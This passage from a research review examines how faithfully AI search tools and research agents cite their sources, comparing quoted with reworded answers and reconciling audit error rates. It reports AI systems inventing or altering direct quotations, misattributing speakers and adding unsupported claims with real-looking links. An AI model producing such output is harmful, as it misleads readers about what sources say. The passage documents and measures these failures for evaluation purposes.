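Most of the failures in quoted answers are sentences with no citation, which a reader can easily see. The failures in the last column are harder to notice because the sentence has a citation, but the citation doesn't support all of it. Paraphrased sentences failed in this way about two and a half times as often as quoted ones, and entailed sentences almost four times as often. The entailed answers contained 92 of these sentences and the quoted answers 43, although the entailed answers had little more than half as many sentences in total.

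Most of Gemini's sentences had no link, which is why its 13.4% looks moderate. Of the roughly 420 sentences with links, 44% were not fully supported, compared with 3% of the cited sentences in quoted answers.

The abstractive row exaggerates the effect of rewording because the prompt told GPT-4 to improve the quoted answer by adding information. The first three rows are a fairer comparison, but quoted answers still had two advantages. Their citations came from string matching, and the researchers had GPT-4 write each answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks.

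For the question about whether two film directors came from the same country, the entailed answer correctly calls Enrique Dawi Argentine, but it cites a quotation that describes his film, not Dawi himself, as Argentine. Another quotation gave Dawi's nationality, but the model didn't cite it. A strict checker would fail the sentence even though the rewording is faithful to the full set of quotations. Worledge and colleagues don't report how many failures were of this kind.

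The workers' mistakes also affect the rates. They judged every citation faulty in 8 of the 43 quoted sentences that failed despite having a citation. The researchers confirmed only three faulty citations in their whole sample of quoted answers, so at least five of the eight were probably false alarms. They don't report how many of the other coverage failures were false alarms.

Even so, the first three rows are probably in the right order. Coverage fell as rewording became freer for all four types of question, and the same happened in the trial where the researchers themselves rated the answers to 80 questions.

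### Out-of-context errors, per citation

All three confirmed faulty citations in quoted answers were out-of-context errors. Reworded answers also had out-of-context errors, but these made up a smaller share of a larger total. The difference in shares doesn't show that quoting causes such errors, and the rates per citation are easier to compare.

| Kind of answer | Citations checked | All faulty citations | Out of context |
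|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 1,383 | 3 (0.2%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Entailed | 998 | 23 (2.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations added later | 193 | 34 (17.6%) | 5 (2.6%) |
| Gemini | 244 | 28 (11.5%) | 1 (0.4%) |

The error rates of 0.2% for quoted answers and 0.1% for entailed ones are not meaningfully different, because there were so few errors and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

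The highest rate, 2.6%, was for answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory. A tool that looks for text resembling a claim can easily pick a sentence that the page only mentions or rejects, because its wording may be just as close to the claim. On these figures, quoting doesn't seem to increase the risk of taking something out of context, but that error remains when quoting removes most other citation errors.

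The true rates are probably higher, because the checkers saw little of each page. They usually saw a snippet of about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, with the cited words highlighted and the web address above. Under the guidelines, they were to consider the whole snippet but didn't need to open any websites. For Gemini, the researchers extracted 1,000 characters centred on the cited sentence.

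The snippet showed that the quotation about property rights came from a quiz, because the instruction to students was right beside it. A snippet would not have shown a correction further down the page or a qualification in the second half of an article. The 0.2% rate therefore covers only errors that can be noticed within about a paragraph. Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate, 30.3%, for copied news summaries, partly because their checkers had the full articles and also counted unclear references.

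Showing only a snippet can also make an answer look worse than it is when the support for a claim is elsewhere on the page. This probably affected reworded sentences more than quoted ones, since a quotation always appears in its own snippet.

The count left out some misleading quotations. When asked what happened to the fourth member of the pop group Destiny's Child, the system strung together eight quotations from an interview with the singer LaTavia Roberson. It began with "I never left Destiny's Child" and never identified her as the speaker. Worledge and colleagues class this as a problem of fluency and usefulness.

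### Time to verify

Worledge and colleagues also timed how long people took to decide whether a sentence's citations supported all of it. Some people read faster than others, so the researchers divided each person's times by that person's average for quoted sentences. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer than quoted ones. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote from memory took up to three times as long.

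Reworded answers took longer to verify partly because they had more links to check. Cited sentences had 1.19 links on average in quoted answers, 1.90 in entailed ones and 3.14 when the Google tool added the links later. But Gemini gave only one link per cited sentence, and people still took longer over its sentences than over those in any answers built from chosen quotations. Unsupported sentences also took extra time, but they don't explain the pattern, because verification time rose with rewording even among fully supported sentences.

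Quoting has a smaller advantage when people check a complete answer, because entailed answers are shorter and have fewer sentences to check. Checking a whole entailed answer took about as long as checking a quoted one, or somewhat longer. Paraphrased answers were the worst to check, because they were as long as quoted answers but had no quotation marks to guide the checker.

Readers who check answers faster may not check them more accurately. *HoT* (2025) tested a method that makes a model highlight the facts it takes from its input. People took 47 seconds on average to judge whether an answer was right with the highlights and 62 seconds without them. With highlights, they recognized 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, which is little better than guessing. Quotation marks could also make readers too confident in wrong answers. Worledge and colleagues list as a limitation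 that they did not test whether citations help readers catch false statements.

### Copied snippets and summaries inside research agents

A more recent study by Hirsch and colleagues, published in August 2026, examined three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three copy or summarize web pages before writing a report, so the researchers could measure mistakes at each stage. For each of 20 questions, they checked up to ten items per agent.

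| System | Output | Written by | Pages used | Items checked | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Copied snippet | Tavily, a search service | 1 | 189 | 3.8% |
| MS-Agent | Copied snippet | GPT-5 nano | 1 | 110 | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Summary | GPT-5 nano | 1 | 110 | 0.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summary | gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 154 | 14.9% |
| AI-Q | Summary | Tavily | up to 3 | 192 | 62.0% |

MS-Agent's copied snippets had more mistakes than its summaries (7 versus 1 out of 110). This seems to reverse the usual result, but chance could explain a gap of that size.

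"Mistake" also has two meanings in the table. A summary sentence counts as a mistake if it adds something or has a citation problem. A whole snippet counts as a mistake if the full page doesn't support it, which is meant to show that it lost necessary context. A snippet of several sentences therefore has more chances to fail than one sentence of a summary. MS-Agent passes along very short pages unchanged instead of summarizing them, so some of the "summaries" may be copied text.

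It is also unclear what the snippet figures measure. In the main description of the method, the judge decides whether the page supports the snippet, but an appendix describes a test for exact wording. If the appendix is right, the 3.8% and 6.4% show how often snippets were miscopied, not how often they lost context. The judge was a model, and nobody checked its verdicts on snippets.

The table suggests that copying from a single page and summarizing it can both have low error rates, and that summarizing several pages together may be much riskier. It can't show whether copying or summarizing is safer for a single page.

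One of the mistakes in AI-Q's multi-page summaries shows how such an error can reach a reader. A summary about a new US Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon said that tracking data would go into joint databases for military and civilian users, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The next agent repeated the claim and added links to real articles. The agent writing the final report then reworded the claim and kept the links. Both agents were faithful to the text they had received, but the reader still gets a false citation.

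### Replacing written notes with snippets

This led Hirsch and colleagues to try removing one stage of rewriting from AI-Q. Normally, research agents write notes that combine several sources, and the agent writing the report receives these notes with the original snippets underneath. The research agents made a mistake in 70.8% of the sentences checked. The team deleted the notes, kept the snippets, and ran the system on 50 questions.

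| Version of AI-Q | Coverage | Precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Notes replaced with snippets | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Told not to use uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised coverage by about 5 points and left the quality score almost the same. The standard errors are about 4 points for coverage and 2 to 3 for precision, so chance could explain the gain in coverage and possibly the gain in precision. All the versions answered the same questions, so a paired test might have given a clearer result, but the paper doesn't include one.

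The experiment supports giving the writing agent copied text to work from. It doesn't show that quoted answers would be more faithful than reworded ones, because the final reports were reworded in every version. One sentence of instructions raised coverage as much as removing the notes did.

*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) reports a much larger effect with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 944 questions. Before the model answered, a program shortened the retrieved passages, either by copying selected sentences or by writing a summary. With copied sentences, average citation precision was 0.49, about the same as with the full passages (0.51). With summaries, average precision was 0.86 when the judge checked the answer against the summary, but 0.12 when the judge checked it against the original sources.

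The 0.12 is probably too low. The program traced a summary back to a source only if one snippet supported it alone, so an accurate summary of two snippets could fail. The summaries were also shorter than the selected sentences, at 8% of the original text compared with 26%. The judge was a model, and no person checked its decisions. But the large gap between the two summary scores is a warning to auditors that an answer can match the notes it came from and still be unfaithful to the sources a reader would open.

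### Why reworded answers fail more often

Comparing quoted answers with paraphrased ones gives the best estimate of the effect of rewording alone, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep exactly the same information. Among sentences with citations, the failure rate was about 3% for quoted answers and 8% for paraphrased ones. Some of that 5-point difference probably comes from badly chosen citations and from keeping the best of ten quoted answers. If the judge was right, GPT-5 nano made only one mistake in 110 summary sentences, which suggests that newer models can reword one page with very few errors.

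Combining sources seems to cause more mistakes. TrajectoryKit is the most useful case because it runs the same model, gpt-oss-20b, at every stage. The model made mistakes in 14.9% of sentences when it summarized one page, 50.0% when it wrote research notes from several, and 92.5% when it wrote the final report from those notes and page summaries. Most mistakes at each stage were unsupported statements, not citation problems.

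Weaker models can't explain that rise or a similar one in MS-Agent. There, GPT-5 mini made mistakes in 46.6% of sentences when writing notes from several pages, while the smaller GPT-5 nano made mistakes in 0.9% when summarizing single pages. However, the later stages also involve longer inputs and text that another agent has already rewritten, so combining sources may not be the only cause.

The choice of model probably still matters when the task is the same, as with the one-page summaries in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. But TrajectoryKit's summarizer accepts up to 200,000 characters of a page, while MS-Agent's accepts only 50,000, so page length may also have contributed to the gap between them.

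In the tests by Worledge and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote answers without any sources, and the Google tool then added citations. Of these citations, 17.6% were faulty, compared with 2.3% in entailed answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of post-hoc citation from the effect of writing from memory.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches more directly, mostly using the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3.1. In generation-time citation, the model produces the answer and its citations together. Two library experts checked 100 answers for each combination of method and dataset. The cited sources supported every claim in 78% of answers with post-hoc citations and 69% of those with generation-time citations. Citations that were invented or outside the expected set appeared in 37% of post-hoc answers and 41%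 of generation-time answers.

This is evidence that post-hoc citation is not always worse, but the comparison favoured the post-hoc systems. In two of the four datasets, they received a finished sentence and only had to find a citation, while the generation-time systems also had to write or rewrite the sentence. The two groups also used different methods, some of which checked their evidence more thoroughly. Giving a system access to retrieved documents improved the results more than changing when it cited them.

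A model's access to the source text may matter too. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had one small model write cited reports on 63 topics and varied how much of each source it could see. Raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters increased the share of cited claims that were supported from 45% to 58%, according to a model judge. When the model received the papers that experts had cited on the topic, the share rose from 37% to 58%. GPT-4 might therefore have made fewer mistakes in Worledge and colleagues' reworded answers if it had seen the full passages and not just the quotations.

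Together, the studies suggest that combining sources is the main problem and that rewording has a smaller effect. This ranking is tentative because the evidence on combining sources comes mostly from one model judge and three complicated systems.

### What rewording adds

Quotation has costs of its own, which an error rate doesn't show. Worledge and colleagues examined samples of quoted answers and found that 144 of 554, or 26%, had received less than the top rating for usefulness. The reasons depended on the type of question:

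- For multi-step questions, 53% of the low-rated answers listed facts without drawing the conclusion.
- For requests to explain something to a third-grader, 72% were in an unsuitable style.
- For medical questions, 80% were too long.

One person asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The quoted answer contained nine quotations, three of which explained how to prick a finger and use a test strip. The entailed answer covered the same material in four sentences and began with the advice to check as often as a doctor recommends, so a reader looking for that advice would find it faster.

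When a quoted answer got less than the top rating for usefulness, the entailed version got the top rating 90% of the time and the paraphrased version 65%. These figures overstate the benefit a little, because another rater would have rated some of the quoted answers higher. But this affects both comparisons, so the gap between 65% and 90% suggests that much of the improvement comes from shortening answers and drawing conclusions.

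The paper's best-known result is that the most abstractive answers were up to 200% more useful than plain snippets. On a scale from 1 to 3, average scores could differ that much only if every snippet scored 1 and every abstractive answer scored 3, so the researchers presumably rescaled the ratings. The raters saw the answers without citations and did not have to check any facts, so a fluent but false answer could score well.

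A system that draws conclusions can also make mistakes that it would avoid by listing quotations. When asked whether Vavan and Kukuyevka are in the same country, the system began its entailed answer with "Yes" and then explained that one is in Iran and the other in Russia. When Gemini was asked which of two films had the older director, it chose the director born in 1956, although its own answer gave the other's birth year as 1937.

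Readers could catch both mistakes because the facts were beside the wrong conclusion. Worledge and colleagues suggest that answers quote the points readers most need to verify and reword the rest, as journalists do, but they did not test this. For the question about blood sugar, a system might quote the instruction to test "as often as your doctor advises" and summarize the description of the equipment.

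## What audits of public AI search tools find, and why their figures differ

Most audits of public AI search tools give one error rate for quoted and reworded text together, because people who use ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews usually take whatever mixture the tool returns. The published rates run from about 11% to more than 60%, though the highest doesn't measure faithfulness. Some of that range reflects real differences between tools, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error.

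### How journalists rated answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. In the study, 271 journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers by hand. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

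Every broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added local ones. The journalists didn't know which tool had written an answer. They had six questions to consider:

1. Is the answer factually accurate?
2. Do the sources that the tool provides support its claims?
3. Do direct quotations match the cited source and name the right speaker?
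4. Is it clear what is opinion and what is fact?
5. Does the answer add opinions that readers could attribute to the broadcaster?
6. Does it give a non-expert enough context?

For each one, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. Inaccuracies, including faulty quotations, affected 20%, and missing context affected 14%. The quotation column below covers only answers that contained quotations.

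| Tool | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| **All four** | 45% | 31% | 14% | 12% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems, while 18% of answers from the other three tools had one. The EBU counted any answer without a link to a specific page as a significant sourcing problem, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. A missing link is a fault because readers can't check the answer, but it doesn't show that Gemini misreported what its sources said. About half of the Gemini answers with links also had a significant sourcing problem.

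The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Broadcasters began each one with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other publishers or to nothing. Journalists noted false or uncheckable claims of this kind in 54% of its answers, and in no more than 4% of any other tool's. The EBU suspects that the instruction prompted these claims. If so, people who ask questions without the instruction would see fewer of them.

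The journalists judged accuracy by the facts on the day of the answer, so the 20% for accuracy isn't a rate of unfaithful answers either. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The answer may well have been faithful to the article, but it was almost 20 years out of date.

### Altered and invented quotations

The journalists found direct quotations in 1,053 answers. The quotations had a significant problem in 12% of those answers and, according to the published counts, a minor problem in another 28% and no problem in 55%. The journalists couldn't tell in the remaining 5%.

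Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham contained three faulty quotations. Two of them, attributed to the trade union and the city council, were not in the cited articles and appear to be invented. The third quoted the union's leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article she said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The meaning is close enough that a checker might accept the new wording as a paraphrase, but Perplexity wrongly presented it as a direct quotation.

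Another altered quotation did change the meaning. The European Parliament had stated that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", and Perplexity turned this into a statement that Turkey had not met them. ChatGPT attributed a real remark about Ukraine's minerals deal to President Volodymyr Zelensky instead of the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. A text search would have caught the altered and invented words, but not the wrong speaker.

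Quotation marks in a commercial chatbot are therefore no guarantee of an exact copy, unlike those in the system that Worledge and colleagues built.

Accurate numbers can mislead too. ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. The source had recorded 219 events, but its researchers had enough information to investigate only 29, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The figures 25 and 219 both appear in the source, so a checker who looked only for them would pass the sentence. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar weakness in chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context.

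### How much depended on the journalists and the questions

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers to the shared questions, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 41-point gap. The tools may work better in some languages than in others, and the EBU acknowledges that journalists may have applied the rating scale differently. It doesn't report how often two journalists agreed when rating the same answer.

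The project teams reviewed every significant issue that the journalists recorded, which was more likely to lower the rates than to raise them.

The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The EBU chose questions that people really ask and didn't try to trick the tools, but a different set of 30 questions could easily have moved the overall figure by several points.

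The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024 and found a significant issue in 51% of answers. About six months later, the share in the BBC's own results was 37%. The tools probably improved, although the questions had also changed and the first test used paid versions of some products.

No further international round seems to have taken place since. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still gave the 2025 figures.

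### Five labels for claims in Google's AI Overviews

In their study of AI Overviews from March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues used a narrower measure. They had a model, Grok 4.1 Fast, judge whether the cited pages supported each claim. The table gives the results for all 98,020 claims, with the researchers' example of each label.

| Label | Claims | Example from an overview | What the cited pages contain |
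|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 82,933 (84.6%) | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | The same fact, stated directly |
| Vague | 4,271 (4.4%) | The 2026 Oscars ceremony should end around 10:30 p.m. | That time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical length of three and a half hours |
| Ambiguous | 1,367 (1.4%) | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director. | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another |
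| Incorrect | 2,609 (2.7%) | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. | A plan to loop around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 6,840 (7.0%) | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, and these make up 11.0% of claims. The retrieved text didn't address 7.0% of claims, and another 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page.

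Another auditor could reasonably have judged some claims differently. The Oscars claim counts as supported, but a strict checker would fail it because the only stated finishing time is for the previous year. The claim about *Good Grief* counts as unsupported, although it passes the "according to" test for the page that gives 2024. The unsupported rate would rise to 15.4% if every vague claim failed, or fall to 9.6% if every ambiguous claim passed.

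Health was the best-supported topic, with 94.8% of claims supported. Jobs and education was the worst, at 76.9%, apart from climate, where the weather had often changed before Xu and colleagues saved the pages. After they removed searches that depended on live information, such as school closures, support was between 85.9% and 94.8% for every topic except climate.

### The same product on medical questions

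An October 2026 study of AI Overviews, *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much less support. Over three days in September, its researchers searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations released by OpenAI. They collected 3,474 usable overviews and treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. They then used a model called HallOumi to check whether each statement's linked pages supported it.

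| Result | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by a linked page | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Not supported by any linked page | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, but without a link | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| No support found, but at least one linked page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |
| **Total** | 24,060 | 100% |

The study's main figure uses only the first two rows. Of these 12,175 statements, 47.1% were supported and 52.9% were not.

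Two people also checked 100 statements by hand. They judged 67 of them supported, while HallOumi had passed 54. After correcting for the model's mistakes, the researchers estimate that 56.7% of the 12,175 statements were supported, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

The hand-checked figure of 67% is better evidence about those 100 statements than HallOumi's verdicts. But the statements may have been easier than average, since HallOumi passed 54% of them and only 47% of the full set. The two people checked different statements, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed.

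Overviews with better support were no more likely to give good medical answers. GPT-4.1 scored the overviews for accuracy and completeness against criteria written by doctors, and the correlation between these scores and the share of supported statements was 0.01. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that the citations were added after the answers were written, but the study couldn't test this.

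### Why one study found 11% unsupported and the other 53%

The two studies examined the same product about five months apart, but they differed in almost every other respect.

| | Xu and colleagues | *Does the Citation Matter?* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches on 19 topics | Health questions |
| Unit | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that could support it | Any page the overview cited | Only pages linked to that statement |
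| Factual statements without a link | Checked against all the cited pages | Left out of the rate |
| Unreadable pages | Claims could count as unsupported | Statements left out unless another linked page supported them |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 52.9% |

Correcting for HallOumi's mistakes lowers the unsupported rate from 52.9% to 43.3%, so its strictness accounts for about 10 of the 42 points between the two rates. Even at the low end of the interval, the rate is 31.4%. Grok's mistakes may explain some of the remaining gap, since both verdicts that people found to be wrong were too generous.

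The health topic doesn't seem to explain the difference, because health claims did better than any others in the study by Xu and colleagues. But that result comes from only 74 overviews, and the questions behind them were probably easier than those in HealthBench. About 40% of all the overviews Xu and colleagues collected answered searches of three words or fewer, while half of the HealthBench questions had at least 31 words.

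Question length alone doesn't seem to matter much. When the medical researchers looked only at single questions of up to 44 words, the support rate rose by less than 3 points, to 49.9%. Other differences between the questions may matter more. Oumi, which makes HallOumi, had found 67% of statements supported in an earlier test of AI Overviews that used the same judge.

The effect of the unit being judged is harder to predict. Judging whole sentences instead of single facts usually raises the error rate, but the medical study passed a paragraph or bullet point if at least half of its factual sentences had support. Under that rule, a paragraph with two factual sentences passes even if one has no support. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

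Much of the difference between the figures probably comes from which pages counted as support. The overviews in the study by Xu and colleagues cited a median of eight pages each, and support on any of them was enough. If Google took a fact from the third page but put the link to the fifth beside it, Xu and colleagues would pass the claim and the medical researchers would fail it. Google may also have combined information from two pages in one sentence. Grok was given all the pages, but HallOumi checked each sentence against one section of one page at a time and required a single section to support the whole sentence, so it could fail a sentence whose parts were supported in different sections.

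Unreadable pages don't explain the gap between the two rates. They raise the lower rate, because Xu and colleagues didn't collect social media pages. In the medical study, 43.5% of the linked statements would still be unsupported even if every statement with an unreadable page had support.

The 11.0% is therefore closer to the chance that a fact in an overview appears nowhere in its sources, while the medical rate is closer to the chance that a reader who follows the link beside a statement won't find support there. The hand-checked sample suggests that this happens for about one health statement in three, with an interval from 25% to 43% if the sample was random.

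Both teams have published their data and code, so another researcher could apply both page rules and both judges to the same overviews. That would show how much of the gap between their figures comes from the page rules and how much from the judges, which neither study can show alone.

The 53% also doesn't show that AI search has got worse since the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, in which 48.5% of sentences lacked full support. Liu and colleagues counted sentences without citations as failures, asked mostly non-medical questions, and used human checkers.

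### Why finding an article's source is a different task

The rate above 60% comes from a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published in March 2025. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar chose 200 articles from 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They evaluated the 1,600 responses by hand and found that the tools answered more than 60% incorrectly. The task was not especially hard, because they picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

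This tests whether a tool can trace a passage to its origin, not whether a cited page supports a claim. A tool can pass either test and fail the other. If it links to a copy of a newspaper article on another news site, it has named the wrong publisher, which matters to the newspaper, but the copy supports every claim that the original would. Another tool may identify the right article and then misreport its contents.

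The Tow Center's figure is therefore useful to publishers who want credit for their work, and to readers who use a chatbot to find where a quotation came from. It doesn't mean that 60% of citations in ordinary answers fail to support the text beside them.

### Questions to ask about a published error rate

1. **Did the checkers compare the answers with their sources or with the truth?** The EBU's 45% combines both, along with missing context and misplaced opinions, so it can't be compared with a rate of unsupported claims.
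2. **How serious did a problem have to be?** If minor issues count, the EBU's figure rises from 45% to 81%.
3. **What is the percentage a share of?** The EBU's 12% for quotations is a share of answers. One with three invented quotations counts once, and so does one with a single bad quotation among ten good ones.
4. **Which pages could count as support?** The possibilities include the highlighted passage, the linked page, every page the answer cites and everything the system retrieved. The error rate usually falls as the list gets longer.
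5. **What happened to claims without a citation?** The medical study left out 4,996 factual statements for this reason. Had it counted them as failures, its support rate would have been 33% instead of 47%.
6. **What happened to pages that nobody could read?** If the medical study had included statements with unreadable pages, its support rate could have been anywhere from 39% to 56%, depending on how many of those pages contained the missing support.
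7. **Who made the judgements?** If a model did, people should have checked some of the claims it passed as well as those it failed, with all the relevant pages available to them.
8. **Who chose the questions, and did the wording steer the tool?** An instruction to use a particular source can create errors that ordinary users would rarely see. Very simple questions can hide errors that they would see often.
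9. **Which version of the product did the researchers test, and when?** ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the journalists collected their answers. By the time the EBU published the results on 21 October 2025, OpenAI had already replaced it with GPT-5.
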